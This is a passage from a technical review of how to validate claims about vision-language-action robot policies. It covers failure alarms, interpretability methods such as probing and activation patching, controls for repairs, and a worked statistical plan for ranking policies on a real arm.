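Singh also tried a separate multiplier for each forecast length, fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth. This brought coverage at one sigma to within ten points of the target at all six lengths tested. Large errors were still too common, and at 100 steps only 84% of outcomes fell within two sigma instead of 95%. The released checkpoint may also have been trained on these episodes. When Singh tested the multipliers on his own models, using episodes not used to train them, they worked in only 72 of 180 cases. Such multipliers have to be refitted and checked on each new model.

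RWM-U's code contains a second estimate of uncertainty, which shows how a signal can lose its meaning in training. Each predictor outputs a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. The training loss draws a random sample from this distribution and squares its distance from the true value *y*. With *ε* as standard random noise, the average loss is

E[(*μ* + *σε* − *y*)²] = (*μ* − *y*)² + *σ*²

The training loss is always lowest at *σ* = 0, however noisy the robot is, so training pushes the estimate towards zero. On the released checkpoint, the estimate was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. RWM-U's developers took the low value as a sign that the environment has little randomness. The policy never uses this estimate, but an alarm based on it would almost never change.

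### Alarms that did worse than counting steps

In the same project, Singh tried to use two checks on the simulator as alarms for the moment when a forecast becomes worse than assuming the robot will stay as it is. Both checks had ranked whole simulators well in at least one pool, but neither worked as a step-by-step alarm.

An alarm based on physically inconsistent joint movements had an AUROC of 0.54, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.68, so it was not distinguishable from chance. The growth rate of small differences had an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.64 for a plain step counter. Singh had registered this second comparison, and the interval for the growth rate's AUROC minus the step counter's was entirely below zero.

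Such a test needs a trivial baseline like the counter, which scored 0.64. Forecasts get worse with time, so almost any signal that rises during a run will seem to predict trouble. A new alarm with an AUROC of 0.62 would look mildly promising against a chance level of 0.5, but it would be worse than the counter, which takes one line of code and uses no data from the robot.

Singh also tested whether it helps to act on an alarm. When the inconsistency score crossed its threshold, the program replaced the simulator's predicted state with the true one and continued the forecast from there. The error over 368 steps was 10.1% higher than with the same number of corrections on a fixed schedule. Corrections triggered by disagreement among predictors, rescaled to the right size, also did no better than scheduled ones. A signal of the kind that had ranked errors well was thus a poor guide to when to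 correct them. A likely reason is that a schedule limits how long any error can grow, whereas an error that an alarm misses can keep growing.

Without the schedule as a comparison, the corrections would have looked like a success, since supplying the true state at almost any time improves a forecast. Similarly, if the success rate rises when a person takes over from a robot arm after an alarm, that may only show that people are good at the task. To credit the alarm, researchers would have to compare the help it prompts with the same amount of help given at fixed or random times.

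Studies of failure detectors rarely test whether acting on a signal prevents failures. Gupta's software did act on one signal, limiting any command that exceeded the speed limit. Success fell from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT and from 62% to 56% for ACT. Gupta reports this as no significant loss, which is fair for a safety limit, but the results give no evidence that limiting commands prevents failures. With 50 episodes per condition, ACT's true loss could also have been considerably more than six points.

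The sensor-fault alarm for legged robots is better suited to such a test, because a repair starts on the step after the alarm and the outcome is whether the robot completes the episode. But however accurate the alarm is, it can't help if a fault makes the robot fall within five seconds, because the rule allows no decision before 5.48 seconds. The faults were present from the start, and 444 of the 454 alarms came at exactly 5.48 seconds.

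## Claims about causes inside the model and how to repair them

An alarm can be useful without explaining a failure, but developers need to know the cause to prevent the next failure. Many papers now look for that cause inside the network. A typical claim is that information from the instruction is lost between the language layers and the action expert. Researchers can test such a claim by changing the suspected part and checking whether the output changes, then repairing it and checking whether failures become less frequent.

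Most of these tests work on activations in the residual stream, a running set of values that each layer of the network reads and adds to.

### Five ways to look inside a policy

Probing tests whether a layer's activations contain a piece of information. A researcher records the activations over many episodes, labels each episode with a property such as the object named in the instruction, and trains a simple classifier on some of the episodes. If the classifier identifies the object in the remaining episodes, the layer contains that information, but the policy may not use it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, probed the late layers of five VLAs and identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy in each model. Yet when they told π0.5 not to carry out a task, it did so anyway in 97% of 30 episodes.

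Activation patching tests whether the activations at one point affect the output. The researcher runs the policy with the correct instruction and saves its activations, then runs it on the same images with an altered instruction, such as "left" instead of "right". A third run keeps the altered instruction but overwrites one layer's activations with the saved ones. If *M* is a score for the output, such as its distance from the correct action, the effect of layer *ℓ* is

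effect(*ℓ*) = *M*(altered run with the saved activations at *ℓ*) − *M*(altered run)

A large effect means the layer carries something that matters for the action. The method needs a separate run for every layer and position, which takes a long time in a large network.

Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. A single backward pass gives the slope of *M* for every activation at once, meaning how fast the score would change if that activation moved slightly. The estimate multiplies this slope by the distance between the altered and saved activations:

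effect(*ℓ*) ≈ (*a*<sub>saved</sub> − *a*<sub>altered</sub>) · (slope of *M* at *a*<sub>altered</sub>)

The estimate is accurate only if *M* is nearly linear between the two points. Suppose a layer had a single activation *a*, which is 0 in the altered run, and *M* = *a*² − *a*. The slope at 0 is −1. If the saved value is 0.1, the estimate is −0.1 and the true change is −0.09. If the saved value is 3, the estimate is −3 and the true change is +6, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

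One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these responses. This second network is trained to represent a layer's activations using a few active "features" from a large set, then reconstruct the activations from those features. Grant and colleagues allowed 64 active features at a time, from a set four or eight times the layer's width. A researcher can look up which situations activate a feature, name it, and switch it off to see what happens.

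In steering, the researcher holds chosen neurons at a fixed value while the robot works. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, chose neurons by the meaning of the words they make more likely. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream, and that pattern favors some words over others. For example, the researchers grouped neurons that favor words related to slowness and increased the activation of the whole group.

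### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a network's insides by the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests, but the levels apply equally well to a robot with a bowl and a bottle in front of it.

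An associational claim is that layer 10's activations differ according to which object the instruction names. An interventional claim is that changing layer 10 changes which object the arm approaches, on average over the tested scenes. A counterfactual claim is that, in one episode where the arm went to the bottle, it would have gone to the bowl if layer 10's activations had been different. These claims are listed from the lowest level to the highest, and evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

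| Method | Level of evidence | What it can support | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Association | Someone can read the target object from layer 10 | The policy uses layer 10 to choose the object |
| Sparse autoencoder alone | Association | This feature is active when the arm nears the bowl | This is the policy's concept of a bowl |
| Activation patching | Intervention | Changing this layer changes the action on the tested inputs | The policy chooses its target in this layer |
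| Attribution patching | Estimate of an intervention | These layers are worth patching | Any effect that real patching has not confirmed |
| Steering | Intervention | Holding these neurons at this value slows the arm | The policy normally sets its speed with these neurons |

The levels for four of the five methods follow from Joshi and colleagues' examples, and the level for attribution patching is an extension of their scheme. None of the five reaches the counterfactual level without further work. A simulator with fixed random numbers helps because researchers can rerun an episode with a single change, whereas a physical arm never repeats an episode exactly. Even then, a change that makes a failed episode succeed may not reverse the cause of the failure, since a different change might also have worked.

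An accurate probe is also consistent with several explanations. An earlier layer might affect both the probed activations and the action, without the probed layer influencing the action itself. With sparse features, a different catalogue of features might describe the same activations equally well. Descriptive labels don't show which catalogue is correct, because automatically generated labels can score highly even on random structure, as Joshi and colleagues point out. A study of robot features should therefore report what its method finds in a network with random weights.

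### When the fast approximation fails

In an October preprint, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in the action experts of two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 steps from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: substituting a synonym, substituting a more general word, substituting an object absent from the scene, reversing a direction, or deleting the text. Their score *M* was the error that the action expert minimises in training, measured against the demonstrated action. They estimated the effect of patching every layer, then patched a selection of layers.

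| Model | Pearson correlation between the two methods | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

On π0.5, the estimates contained almost no information about the real effects. The errors were worst for reversed directions. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while real patching gave strongly negative ones. By Wulff and Cangelosi's formula, a negative effect means that restoring the correct activations reduced the error, as expected of a policy that uses directions. They interpret negative values the opposite way when discussing the late layers, so it is uncertain whether a given effect is a reduction or an increase in error, but the two methods disagree either way.

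This is a failure of the measurement method, since both methods are meant to measure the same quantity in the same checkpoint on the same inputs. π0.5 may well process language differently from GR00T N1.7, but that could not make two contradictory measurements of π0.5 both correct. A real difference between the models would appear as different results under real patching.

Wulff and Cangelosi infer from the size of the attribution effects that GR00T N1.7 is more sensitive to altered instructions than π0.5. But they also find that attribution patching underestimates the effects of most layers in π0.5, so the smaller numbers for that model may come from the method. The same problem weakens their finding that π0.5 reacts more to changed verbs than to changed nouns. Their finding that GR00T N1.7 reacts more to changed nouns is better supported, because attribution patching worked on that model.

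Nobody has yet explained why the estimates failed on π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi emphasise early layers, such as 0, 1 and 5, and suggest that small departures from a straight line accumulate over the many layers between these and the output. That is reasonable, but GR00T N1.7's action module has 32 layers and π0.5's has 18, so depth alone should have made the estimates worse on GR00T. Wulff and Cangelosi also report that, for alterations other than reversed directions, the estimates on π0.5 were fairly good in early layers and too small in later ones, which doesn't fit the explanation either.

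The good result on GR00T N1.7 is as narrow as the bad one on π0.5. Each comes from a single checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO-10, and the layers of one network are not independent units. A team that wants to use attribution patching on a new policy should first check its estimates by actually patching a sample of the layers. Patching 18 layers takes 18 extra runs per input, which is practical for a few hundred inputs.

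Neither kind of patching showed whether the policies understood the instructions. Wulff and Cangelosi ran no rollouts and always compared the output with the original demonstration. A policy that correctly moved left when the altered instruction said "left" would therefore score as badly as one whose actions were merely disrupted by the new word. They acknowledge this and claim only that language influences the action.

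Their data also show that a small internal change can have a large effect on the action. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the action, although the overall pattern of activations hardly changed. Someone who measured only the similarity of the activations would have concluded that the model barely responded to the new direction.

### How widely the findings hold

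| Study | What it changed | VLAs | Where it measured the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | Held groups of neurons at a fixed value | OpenVLA, π0-FAST | Simulation for OpenVLA, a UR5 arm for π0-FAST |
| *VLA-Trace* | Blocked the flow of information between image, text and action | Mainly π0.5 and OpenVLA | Simulation |
| Grant and colleagues | Replaced activations with those from another task | π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 | Simulation for all five, a UR10e arm for π0.5 |
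| Wulff and Cangelosi | Patched activations between instructions | π0.5, GR00T N1.7 | Recorded data |

π0.5 appears in three of these studies and some version of OpenVLA in three, so when two papers agree, they may only be agreeing about the same model.

Häon and colleagues made the smallest changes, to groups of 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA. Over ten simulated tasks, the gripper moved 28% further on average when they turned up "fast" neurons than when they turned up "slow" ones. The effect sizes ranged from just below zero to 1.4, so the difference was apparently reversed in at least one comparison. On the physical arm, intervening on "low" and "slow" neurons produced the lowest and slowest motion, but intervening on "high" and "fast" neurons had about the same effect as no intervention. Intervening on randomly chosen neurons also had little effect, which is good evidence that the choice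 of neurons mattered for "low" and "slow".

The speed result on the arm was open-loop. The arm carried out only the unsteered actions, and Häon and colleagues calculated how far the steered actions would have moved it. They also warn that a group of neurons can change meaning between models and tasks, so a "slow" group chosen on one policy needs testing again on another.

*VLA-Trace* reports that blocking attention, the mechanism that passes information from one position in a network to another, gave opposite results for its two main models. The table gives the success rates, each over 200 episodes.

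| Blocked connection | π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 93.5% | 74.5% | 58% |
| Action from text | 96.5% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Action from image | 4% | 0% | 16% | 1% |
| Image and text from each other | 11.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image and text from each other, and action from text | 10.5% | 71.5% | 0% | 0% |

On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 did just as well when its action expert could not read the text, while OpenVLA failed every time its text positions were blocked. π0.5 still uses the instruction, which can reach the action expert through the image positions because image and text positions exchange information before the policy generates any action. Blocking that exchange cut success to 11.5% (fourth row), about what a policy with one fixed goal would score. OpenVLA's prompt comes after the image, so its text positions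 may also carry visual information, and blocking them may remove that information along with the words.

Another problem with this kind of intervention is that some of the damage probably comes from putting the network into a state that did not occur in training, as happens with unfamiliar inputs. In the LIBERO-10 results for π0.5, blocking the exchange between image and text reduced success to 0%, and blocking the action expert's access to the text reduced it to 39%, but blocking both left it at 71.5%. If each block only removed information that the policy needed, blocking both could not result in a higher success rate than blocking one.

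Grant and colleagues made the largest changes. They recorded the policy's activations during a successful episode of one task, then wrote them back in at every step of an episode with a different scene and instruction. π0.5's motion resembled the recorded task more than the requested one in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They conclude that the policy has learned "coordinate-bound" motor programs, tied to absolute positions in the workspace, and that this explains why VLAs fail when an object moves a few centimetres.

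The intervention seems too strong to support that conclusion. Grant and colleagues overwrote all 50 action positions in layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer expert, so very little of the network remained to respond to the new scene. A policy would then tend to repeat the recorded motion however it represented its task. Random activations of the same size did not have this effect, which shows that the content of the recording matters but not that it consists of coordinates. Halving the strength of the intervention gave the same result, which counts somewhat in their favour. Sending the recorded motor commands to the arm without using the network would be a useful comparison.

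Their own trials on the UR10e arm give another reason for doubt. After someone moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, π0.5 with the recorded activations went to the old position in 50 of 50 trials. Without the recorded activations, which is how people would actually use the policy, it went to the new position, so it was not tied to the old coordinates in those trials.

Some findings recurred across the five VLAs. Probes could identify the type of prompt in all of them, and inserting activations from another task reduced success at the requested task to 0–5%. On four of the five, an edit at the instruction positions made the policy choose the right goal without an instruction, while random edits did not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate language pathway.

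Other findings depended on the model. OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA followed the recorded task nearly as reliably as π0.5, at 96.4% and 99.8%, but the rates were only 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. These rates exclude steps in which the motion resembled both tasks about equally, which made up 60% of all steps for X-VLA. GR00T's rate fell to 6.7% when Grant and colleagues compared the gripper's velocity instead of the policy's actions.

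The sparse autoencoders also gave different results on different models. Grant and colleagues trained one version on each action position separately and another on the average over positions, then ran each policy on the reconstructed activations.

| Model | Success with separate positions | Success with averaged positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
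| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |

π0.5's collapse is striking because the averaged version rebuilt its training data with an error of at most 5%, so accurate reconstruction was no guarantee that the policy would still work. The differences between models are partly due to the tool, however. When Grant and colleagues changed how they wrote the rebuilt activations back into the network, OpenVLA-OFT's collapse disappeared.

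### An attribution score meant to predict generalization

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Embodied Interpretability* that a score based on attribution predicts how well a policy generalizes. They blur random sets of image patches and record how much π0.5's predicted action changes each time. A patch is important if blurring it changes the action a lot. The score, called the nuisance mass ratio, is the share of the most important patches that lie in irrelevant parts of the image, such as the wall. If 3 of the 10 most important patches show the wall, the ratio is 0.3.

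Over 41 tasks in the simulator RLBench, the ratio had a Pearson correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so π0.5 tended to do worse on tasks in which the background affected its actions more. The graph has 205 points because Zhang and colleagues tested each task with five random seeds, but 41 is a better count of the independent units for a claim about tasks. The result is promising, but it comes from one simulator and one policy, so the sample size for a claim about which policies generalize is only one.

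Zhang and colleagues made no prediction before seeing the results. They tried five definitions of "most important", from the top 1% to the top 20% of total importance, and −0.77 is the strongest of the five correlations. The mix of tasks may also have strengthened the correlation. Fine-tuning had covered only 18 of the 41 tasks. If π0.5 both succeeds more often and depends less on the background in those tasks, the gap between the two groups could produce a strong correlation even if the ratio did not predict success within either group. A correlation for the 23 unfamiliar tasks alone would be more informative.

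Blurring a patch is an intervention, so the method can support claims about what affects π0.5's predicted actions. The link between the ratio and success is still an association. To test that link outside the original setting, researchers could keep the 10% definition unchanged, apply it to policies of other designs, and record the expected order of success before running any of them. The ratio would also have to predict success better than knowing which tasks were in the training data.

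### What a repair has to show

As with LangForce's training method, a successful repair does not by itself confirm the diagnosis behind it. The repaired policy may have improved because of other factors, such as more computation or more careful tuning. Several controls can separate these explanations.

| Control | How to run it | Expected result if the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Equal extra training | Give another copy the same data, training steps and tuning effort, with an added objective unrelated to the diagnosis | Much less improvement |
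| A fix for the wrong cause | Apply an equally elaborate repair to a part that the diagnosis clears | Little or no improvement |
| Failures that should remain | List in advance the failures that have another cause | These continue at about the same rate |
| A policy without the fault | Apply the repair where the diagnostic finds nothing wrong | Little or no improvement |

Researchers should also measure the diagnosed fault again after the repair. If the repair only partly works, the fault may have other causes. Singh's change to the ensemble's averaging, for example, closed only part of the gap between disagreement and error.

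*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a good case for these controls because it offers both a diagnosis and a repair. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on robot demonstrations erodes the way a pretrained model organises its activations by meaning. They measured this in π0 with a probe that matches layer 10 activations to the right instruction, on tasks the probe had not seen. The pretrained model scored about 63%, and no later checkpoint returned to that level.

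Across six checkpoints of the fine-tuning run, the probe's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.943 with success on LIBERO-Pro. With no ties, this means the two rankings differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. The checkpoints come from one training run, so they are not independent. However, both measures rose and then fell, a pattern that a quantity that only increased with training would not have matched.

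The repair adds a training objective that pulls layer 10's activations towards a representation of the instruction from EgoHOD, a separate network trained on videos of hands manipulating objects. The added parts are needed only in training. On SIMPLER, with three training seeds per model, average success rose from 36.1% to 43.8% for π0, from 43.1% to 50.3% for SpatialVLA and from 59.7% to 65.3% for GR00T N1.6. Xu and colleagues also tested π0 on a physical two-armed robot that picked up fruit.

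| Condition | π0 | π0 with the repair | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 75.0% | 92.5% | 17.5 |
| Reworded instructions | 75.0% | 85.0% | 10 |
| New backgrounds and distractors | 57.5% | 75.0% | 17.5 |
| New objects | 52.5% | 77.5% | 25 |
| New positions | 32.5% | 57.5% | 25 |
| New combinations of object and destination | 30.0% | 60.0% | 30 |

These results are strong evidence that the repair works but much weaker evidence for why it works, because success rose in every condition, leaving no unaffected failures for comparison. If lost meaning were the main problem, one might expect large gains for new combinations and smaller gains when only the positions changed. The gains for new combinations were large, but the gains for changed positions were not smaller. Reworded instructions had the smallest gain, though π0 also had less room to improve there. Xu and colleagues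 did not say beforehand which failures the repair should leave unchanged.

They did run a partial control for extra training, on SpatialVLA, in which the added objective grouped activations from the same task without using an outside representation of the instruction. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning but much worse than the full repair. Some of the benefit therefore comes from grouping by task, and the rest seems to need the outside network. Gains were smaller when they attached the objective to layers near the beginning or end of the network, which fits the diagnosis but would also fit any objective that works best in the middle layers.

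Researchers could easily add a fix for the wrong cause as a control. They could shuffle the instructions between tasks once, so that all "put the spoon on the towel" episodes move towards the representation of a different task's instruction. The objective would still group episodes by task and use the same outside network, but each group would be matched to the wrong meaning. If this version did as well as the original, the organisation by meaning could not be the reason for the improvement.

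GR00T N1.6 is close to a policy without the fault. Xu and colleagues kept its vision-language network frozen, so fine-tuning could not degrade that network, although it could still change the action module. The repair still raised average success by 5.6 points. Most of that gain came from stacking blocks, which rose from 5.6% to 23.6%, while the other three tasks rose by at most 2.8 points. Either the relevant loss of meaning occurs in the action module, or the repair also helps in some other way. Running the probe on GR00T before and after the repair would help distinguish between these explanations.

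### Repairing the software around the model

The cause of a failure can also lie outside the policy's weights. Some robots run on a general-purpose AI model connected through a harness, the software that supplies its tools, passes on camera images and turns its output into motion. Anthropic tested such models on balancing, walking and grasping, and found that their performance depended heavily on how they were connected to the robot. They mostly failed when driving the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when supervising a pretrained controller. A low score may therefore be due to the harness rather than the model.

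*Robotics Harness Optimization* compares two ways for a coding agent to write a robot's control program, using the same model and tools. The agent solved 210 of 700 held-out trials (30%) when it wrote the program in a single turn, and 490 of 700 (70%) when a loop reflected on the code and evolved it. The finished program makes no calls to a language model while the robot works, so the advantage must come from the program and not from extra reasoning during the trial.

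The project attributes the gain to the loop and adds that the single-turn agent did no better when it could think for longer. This partly controls for extra effort, but longer thinking is not equivalent if the loop also lets the agent try its code and see the result. A fairer comparison would let the single-turn agent write as many independent programs as the loop tries, test them all and keep the best. If the loop still did much better, that would be good evidence that revising the code matters. The figures also come from the project itself, which is common in robotics according to *Robocurve*, Y Combinator's profile of a company that builds independent benchmarks.

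When two complete harnesses differ in many ways, swapping parts between them is more informative than comparing their scores. Suppose that, with the same model, harness A succeeds in 90% of trials and harness B in 60%, and someone suspects that A's tools cause the gap. The obvious repair is to move A's tools into B. If B's success rate then rises to 85%, the tools can produce most of the difference, at least in combination with the rest of B.

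The reverse swap, putting B's tools into A, is just as important. If A falls to 65%, both results suggest that the tools explain the difference. If A stays at 90%, its other parts can make up for worse tools, and the tools are only one of several ways to reach a high score. Both swaps might also lower success because the tools and prompts no longer fit together, in which case neither part alone explains A's higher score. To rule out damage from the swapping procedure, the researchers should also remove B's own tools and reinstall them in the same way. B should still score 60%.

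## A validation plan worked through, with costs and objections

The five kinds of claim need different tests. For each one, the table gives the least demanding external test that would support it, the result that would refute it, and how the claim could be worded if it passed. The table is a proposal based on the cases above, not an established standard.

| Kind of claim | Least external test | Result that would refute it | Wording that a pass permits |
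|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses or ignores an input | New scenes in which the words and the usual location point to different objects, with a negative and a positive control | The robot mostly goes to the object that the claim rules out | "In scenes like these, this policy chose by location, not by the words" |
| A cheap test ranks policies | At least six new policies of similar strength, from separate training runs and new families, on a real robot | The correlation is clearly below a minimum fixed in advance | "The test ranked these policies on this robot better than chance" |
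| A signal warns of failure | New tasks or a new policy, with the old threshold and a step counter for comparison | The alarm does no better than the step counter, or comes too late to act on | "On these tasks, the alarm caught this share of failures in time, at this false-alarm rate" |
| An internal component causes the behaviour | The same intervention on a policy from another training run, with a random change of equal size as a control | Behaviour changes no more than under the random change | "Changing this component changed which object these policies chose" |
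| A repair follows from the diagnosis | New training runs with the repair, and others with an equally elaborate fix for the wrong cause | The fix for the wrong cause works as well | "The repair helped more than a comparable one that ignored the diagnosis" |

### The claim and the frozen score

An invented example shows what the second row involves. A laboratory has developed an instruction-swap score for policies that move household objects with one arm. In each of 100 simulated scenes, the policy runs twice from the same starting position, and the instruction names a different object each time. The score is the share of scenes in which the gripper goes to the named object both times. The researchers tuned the score on six checkpoints in one simulator, where it ranked them in almost the same order as simulated success did. They now claim that the score ranks policies by real-robot success.

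The development data can't support this claim because none of them come from a real robot. The claim also has no stated scope. A testable version would be "Among VLAs fine-tuned to pick up objects from a table with a Franka arm, those with a higher score succeed more often on the physical arm when several objects are in view." This excludes other robots, longer tasks, and scenes with a single object, where a policy could succeed without using the instruction.

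The researchers then freeze the simulator version, the 100 scenes, the random seeds and the code that decides which object the gripper reached. They compute the score for every new policy and submit the predicted ranking to an outside registry before the first real trial.

They should also run the analysis code on made-up results before registering it. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a study of vision-language models that judge whether a robot has succeeded, froze a script that counted a category of cases its own general rule excluded. The study rightly reported the result with and without those cases, but a practice run might have caught the mistake.

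### Choosing policies and running trials

The test uses 12 new policies, three from each of four families. A family is a set of policies that start from the same pretrained network, and none of the four was used to develop the score. The researchers list all the policies that meet written criteria and draw at random from each family. They should not choose policies by their scores, because taking only very high and very low ones would raise the correlation.

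The main outcome is success, which needs a precise definition. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over as it put it down. Two of the three observers called this a failure and the third a success. The paper recommends that the behaviour's designer write the criteria and that someone else apply them, since this exposes ambiguities. For the invented test, success could mean that within 60 seconds the named object is inside a marked square, the gripper has let go of it, and no other object is in the square. Before registering this definition, the team should apply it to an arm that never moves, since Singh's registered reward turned out to favour standing still.

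The trials take place in 50 rounds, and in each round all 12 policies run once from the same layout, in random order. This protects the comparison from changes in the laboratory, whose effects can be larger than the differences between policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight trials from the same starting positions. Arkhangelskiy (2026) reports in *PhAIL*, a benchmark from Positronic Robotics, that moving a camera and a bin relative to each other changed one policy's completion rate by 22 points. If some policies ran before such a change and others after it, the ranking would partly reflect when each policy was tested.

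The operator should not know which policy is running, and the graders should see videos without policy names or predicted scores. Blinding is practical on real hardware. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) compared policies in blind, randomised trials. Arkhangelskiy counts 50 real trials per condition.

### What 600 trials can show

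With *n* trials and a true success rate *p*, the standard error of a measured rate is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] = √(0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.071

At a 50% success rate, each policy's measured rate therefore has a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The difference between two policies has a standard error of about 10 points, so the test will often rank two similar policies in the wrong order. Arkhangelskiy calculates that a 5-point margin would take about 380 trials per policy, and reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two policies would take 600 to 1,500 paired trials.

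The ranking test can use fewer trials per policy because it evaluates the overall order, not any one pair. But the policies still have to differ by more than the noise. Suppose their true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. The variance from real differences is 15² = 225, and the noise adds about 50. Even a perfect predictor of the true rates would have an average correlation of only about √(225/275) = 0.90 with the measured ones. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 7 points, this ceiling would fall to about 0.70. The standard deviation of the 12 measured rates is therefore checked before anyone looks at the correlation. If it is below 15 points, the policies are recorded as too similar to rank.

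Suppose the policies pass this check and the rank correlation between score and success is 0.8. An approximate interval comes from Fisher's transformation,

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

which turns 0.8 into 1.10. The standard error of *z* is 1/√(12 − 3) = 0.33, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.45 to 1.75. Converted back, this is a correlation between 0.42 and 0.94. Fisher derived the method for Pearson's coefficient, and a common correction for ranks widens the interval to between 0.33 and 0.95.

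Both intervals assume 12 independent policies. If policies in the same family resemble each other, the test provides less evidence than that number suggests. As a rough guide, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number per family and *ρ* is the correlation within a family. With three policies per family and *ρ* = 0.5, the 12 policies provide about as much evidence as six independent ones. The interval from Fisher's method would then run from −0.03 to 0.98. Because this includes zero, the test would no longer rule out a useless score.

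Adding policies helps more than adding trials per policy. If the observed correlation stayed at 0.8, testing 24 independent policies with 50 trials each would narrow the interval to between 0.59 and 0.91. Giving the original 12 policies 100 trials each would use the same 1,200 trials but leave the interval at 0.42 to 0.94, although the added precision would slightly raise the ceiling on the correlation.

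### Verdicts and wording

The researchers also have to decide in advance which results will count as a pass or a fail. Suppose the score needs a correlation of at least 0.7 to be useful for choosing policies. The claim passes if the whole interval from Fisher's method is above 0, and fails if the whole interval is below 0.7. Any other result leaves the claim unsettled. With 12 policies, an observed correlation of about 0.58 or more passes, and one of about 0.21 or less fails.

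| Observed correlation | Approximate 95% interval | Verdict | New wording of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.42 to 0.94 | Supported | "The score ranked 12 VLAs from four families by success on a Franka arm better than chance, but the strength of the relationship is uncertain" |
| 0.4 | −0.23 to 0.79 | Not settled | "The score ranked six checkpoints in simulation, and a test on 12 real policies was too small to tell whether it ranks them" |
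| 0.1 | −0.50 to 0.64 | Refuted | "The score is not a useful way to rank policies like these for a Franka arm" |

A useless score would pass the test about one time in 40, fail about three times in four, and otherwise get an inconclusive result. A pass is therefore better evidence that a relationship exists than that it is strong enough to be useful.

The three verdicts may not cover every outcome. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, registered a three-way decision rule and later found that it had missed a possible outcome. It recommends that future registrations name that outcome. In the invented test, the outcome most likely to be missed is a high correlation that depends on one family. The researchers could recompute the correlation with each family left out in turn, and record the result as unsettled across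 families if any of these correlations falls below 0.5.

They should also report how well ordinary success in the same simulator ranks the 12 policies. If ordinary success ranks them as well as the instruction-swap score does, there is little reason to use the new score. With so few policies, only a large difference between the two correlations would be clear, so this comparison works better as a secondary result.

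If the claim fails, the developers can use the 12 policies to improve the score, but those policies then become part of its development setting, so the revised score must be tested on new ones. *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?* (2026), a study of statistical prediction rather than robots, was designed for this kind of sequence. It developed a diagnostic on five pairs, each combining a dataset with a shift in the data, then froze the diagnostic and tested it on seven more pairs in two batches. It used four further pairs for a prospective test of the final method for choosing between models.

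### A narrower claim and a broader one

A claim about one checkpoint needs a much smaller test. A single policy can't be ranked, so the claim might become "this checkpoint, which has a high score, picks the named object at least 80% of the time on our arm." The independent unit is now a trial in a new scene, and 50 trials may be enough. If the robot picked the named object in 46 of them, the 95% interval would run from 81% to 98%. That would support the claim about the checkpoint but would provide almost no evidence about the score, since a checkpoint with a low score might have done just as well.

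Testing a claim about "VLAs in general" would require many more families and at least one other robot. Ten families with three policies each, tested 50 times on each of two robots, would take 3,000 trials. If the correlation on one robot was 0.8 and all 30 policies were independent, the interval would run from 0.62 to 0.90. If the policies in each family were so alike that each family counted as a single data point, it would run from 0.34 to 0.95. Even a clear pass would support a claim only about the families and robots tested, so "VLAs from ten families on two arms" would be better wording than "VLAs in general".

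### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Researchers can sometimes run fewer trials by checking the results as they arrive. They can't do this safely with an ordinary significance test, because each extra look makes a low p-value by chance more likely. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) points out that Barnard's test, a powerful way to compare two success rates after a fixed number of trials, provides no direct way to choose that number beforehand.

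Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, solve both problems for a comparison of two policies with a method called N-SCORE. It starts with an evidence total of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies the total by

1 + *ξ*(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>)

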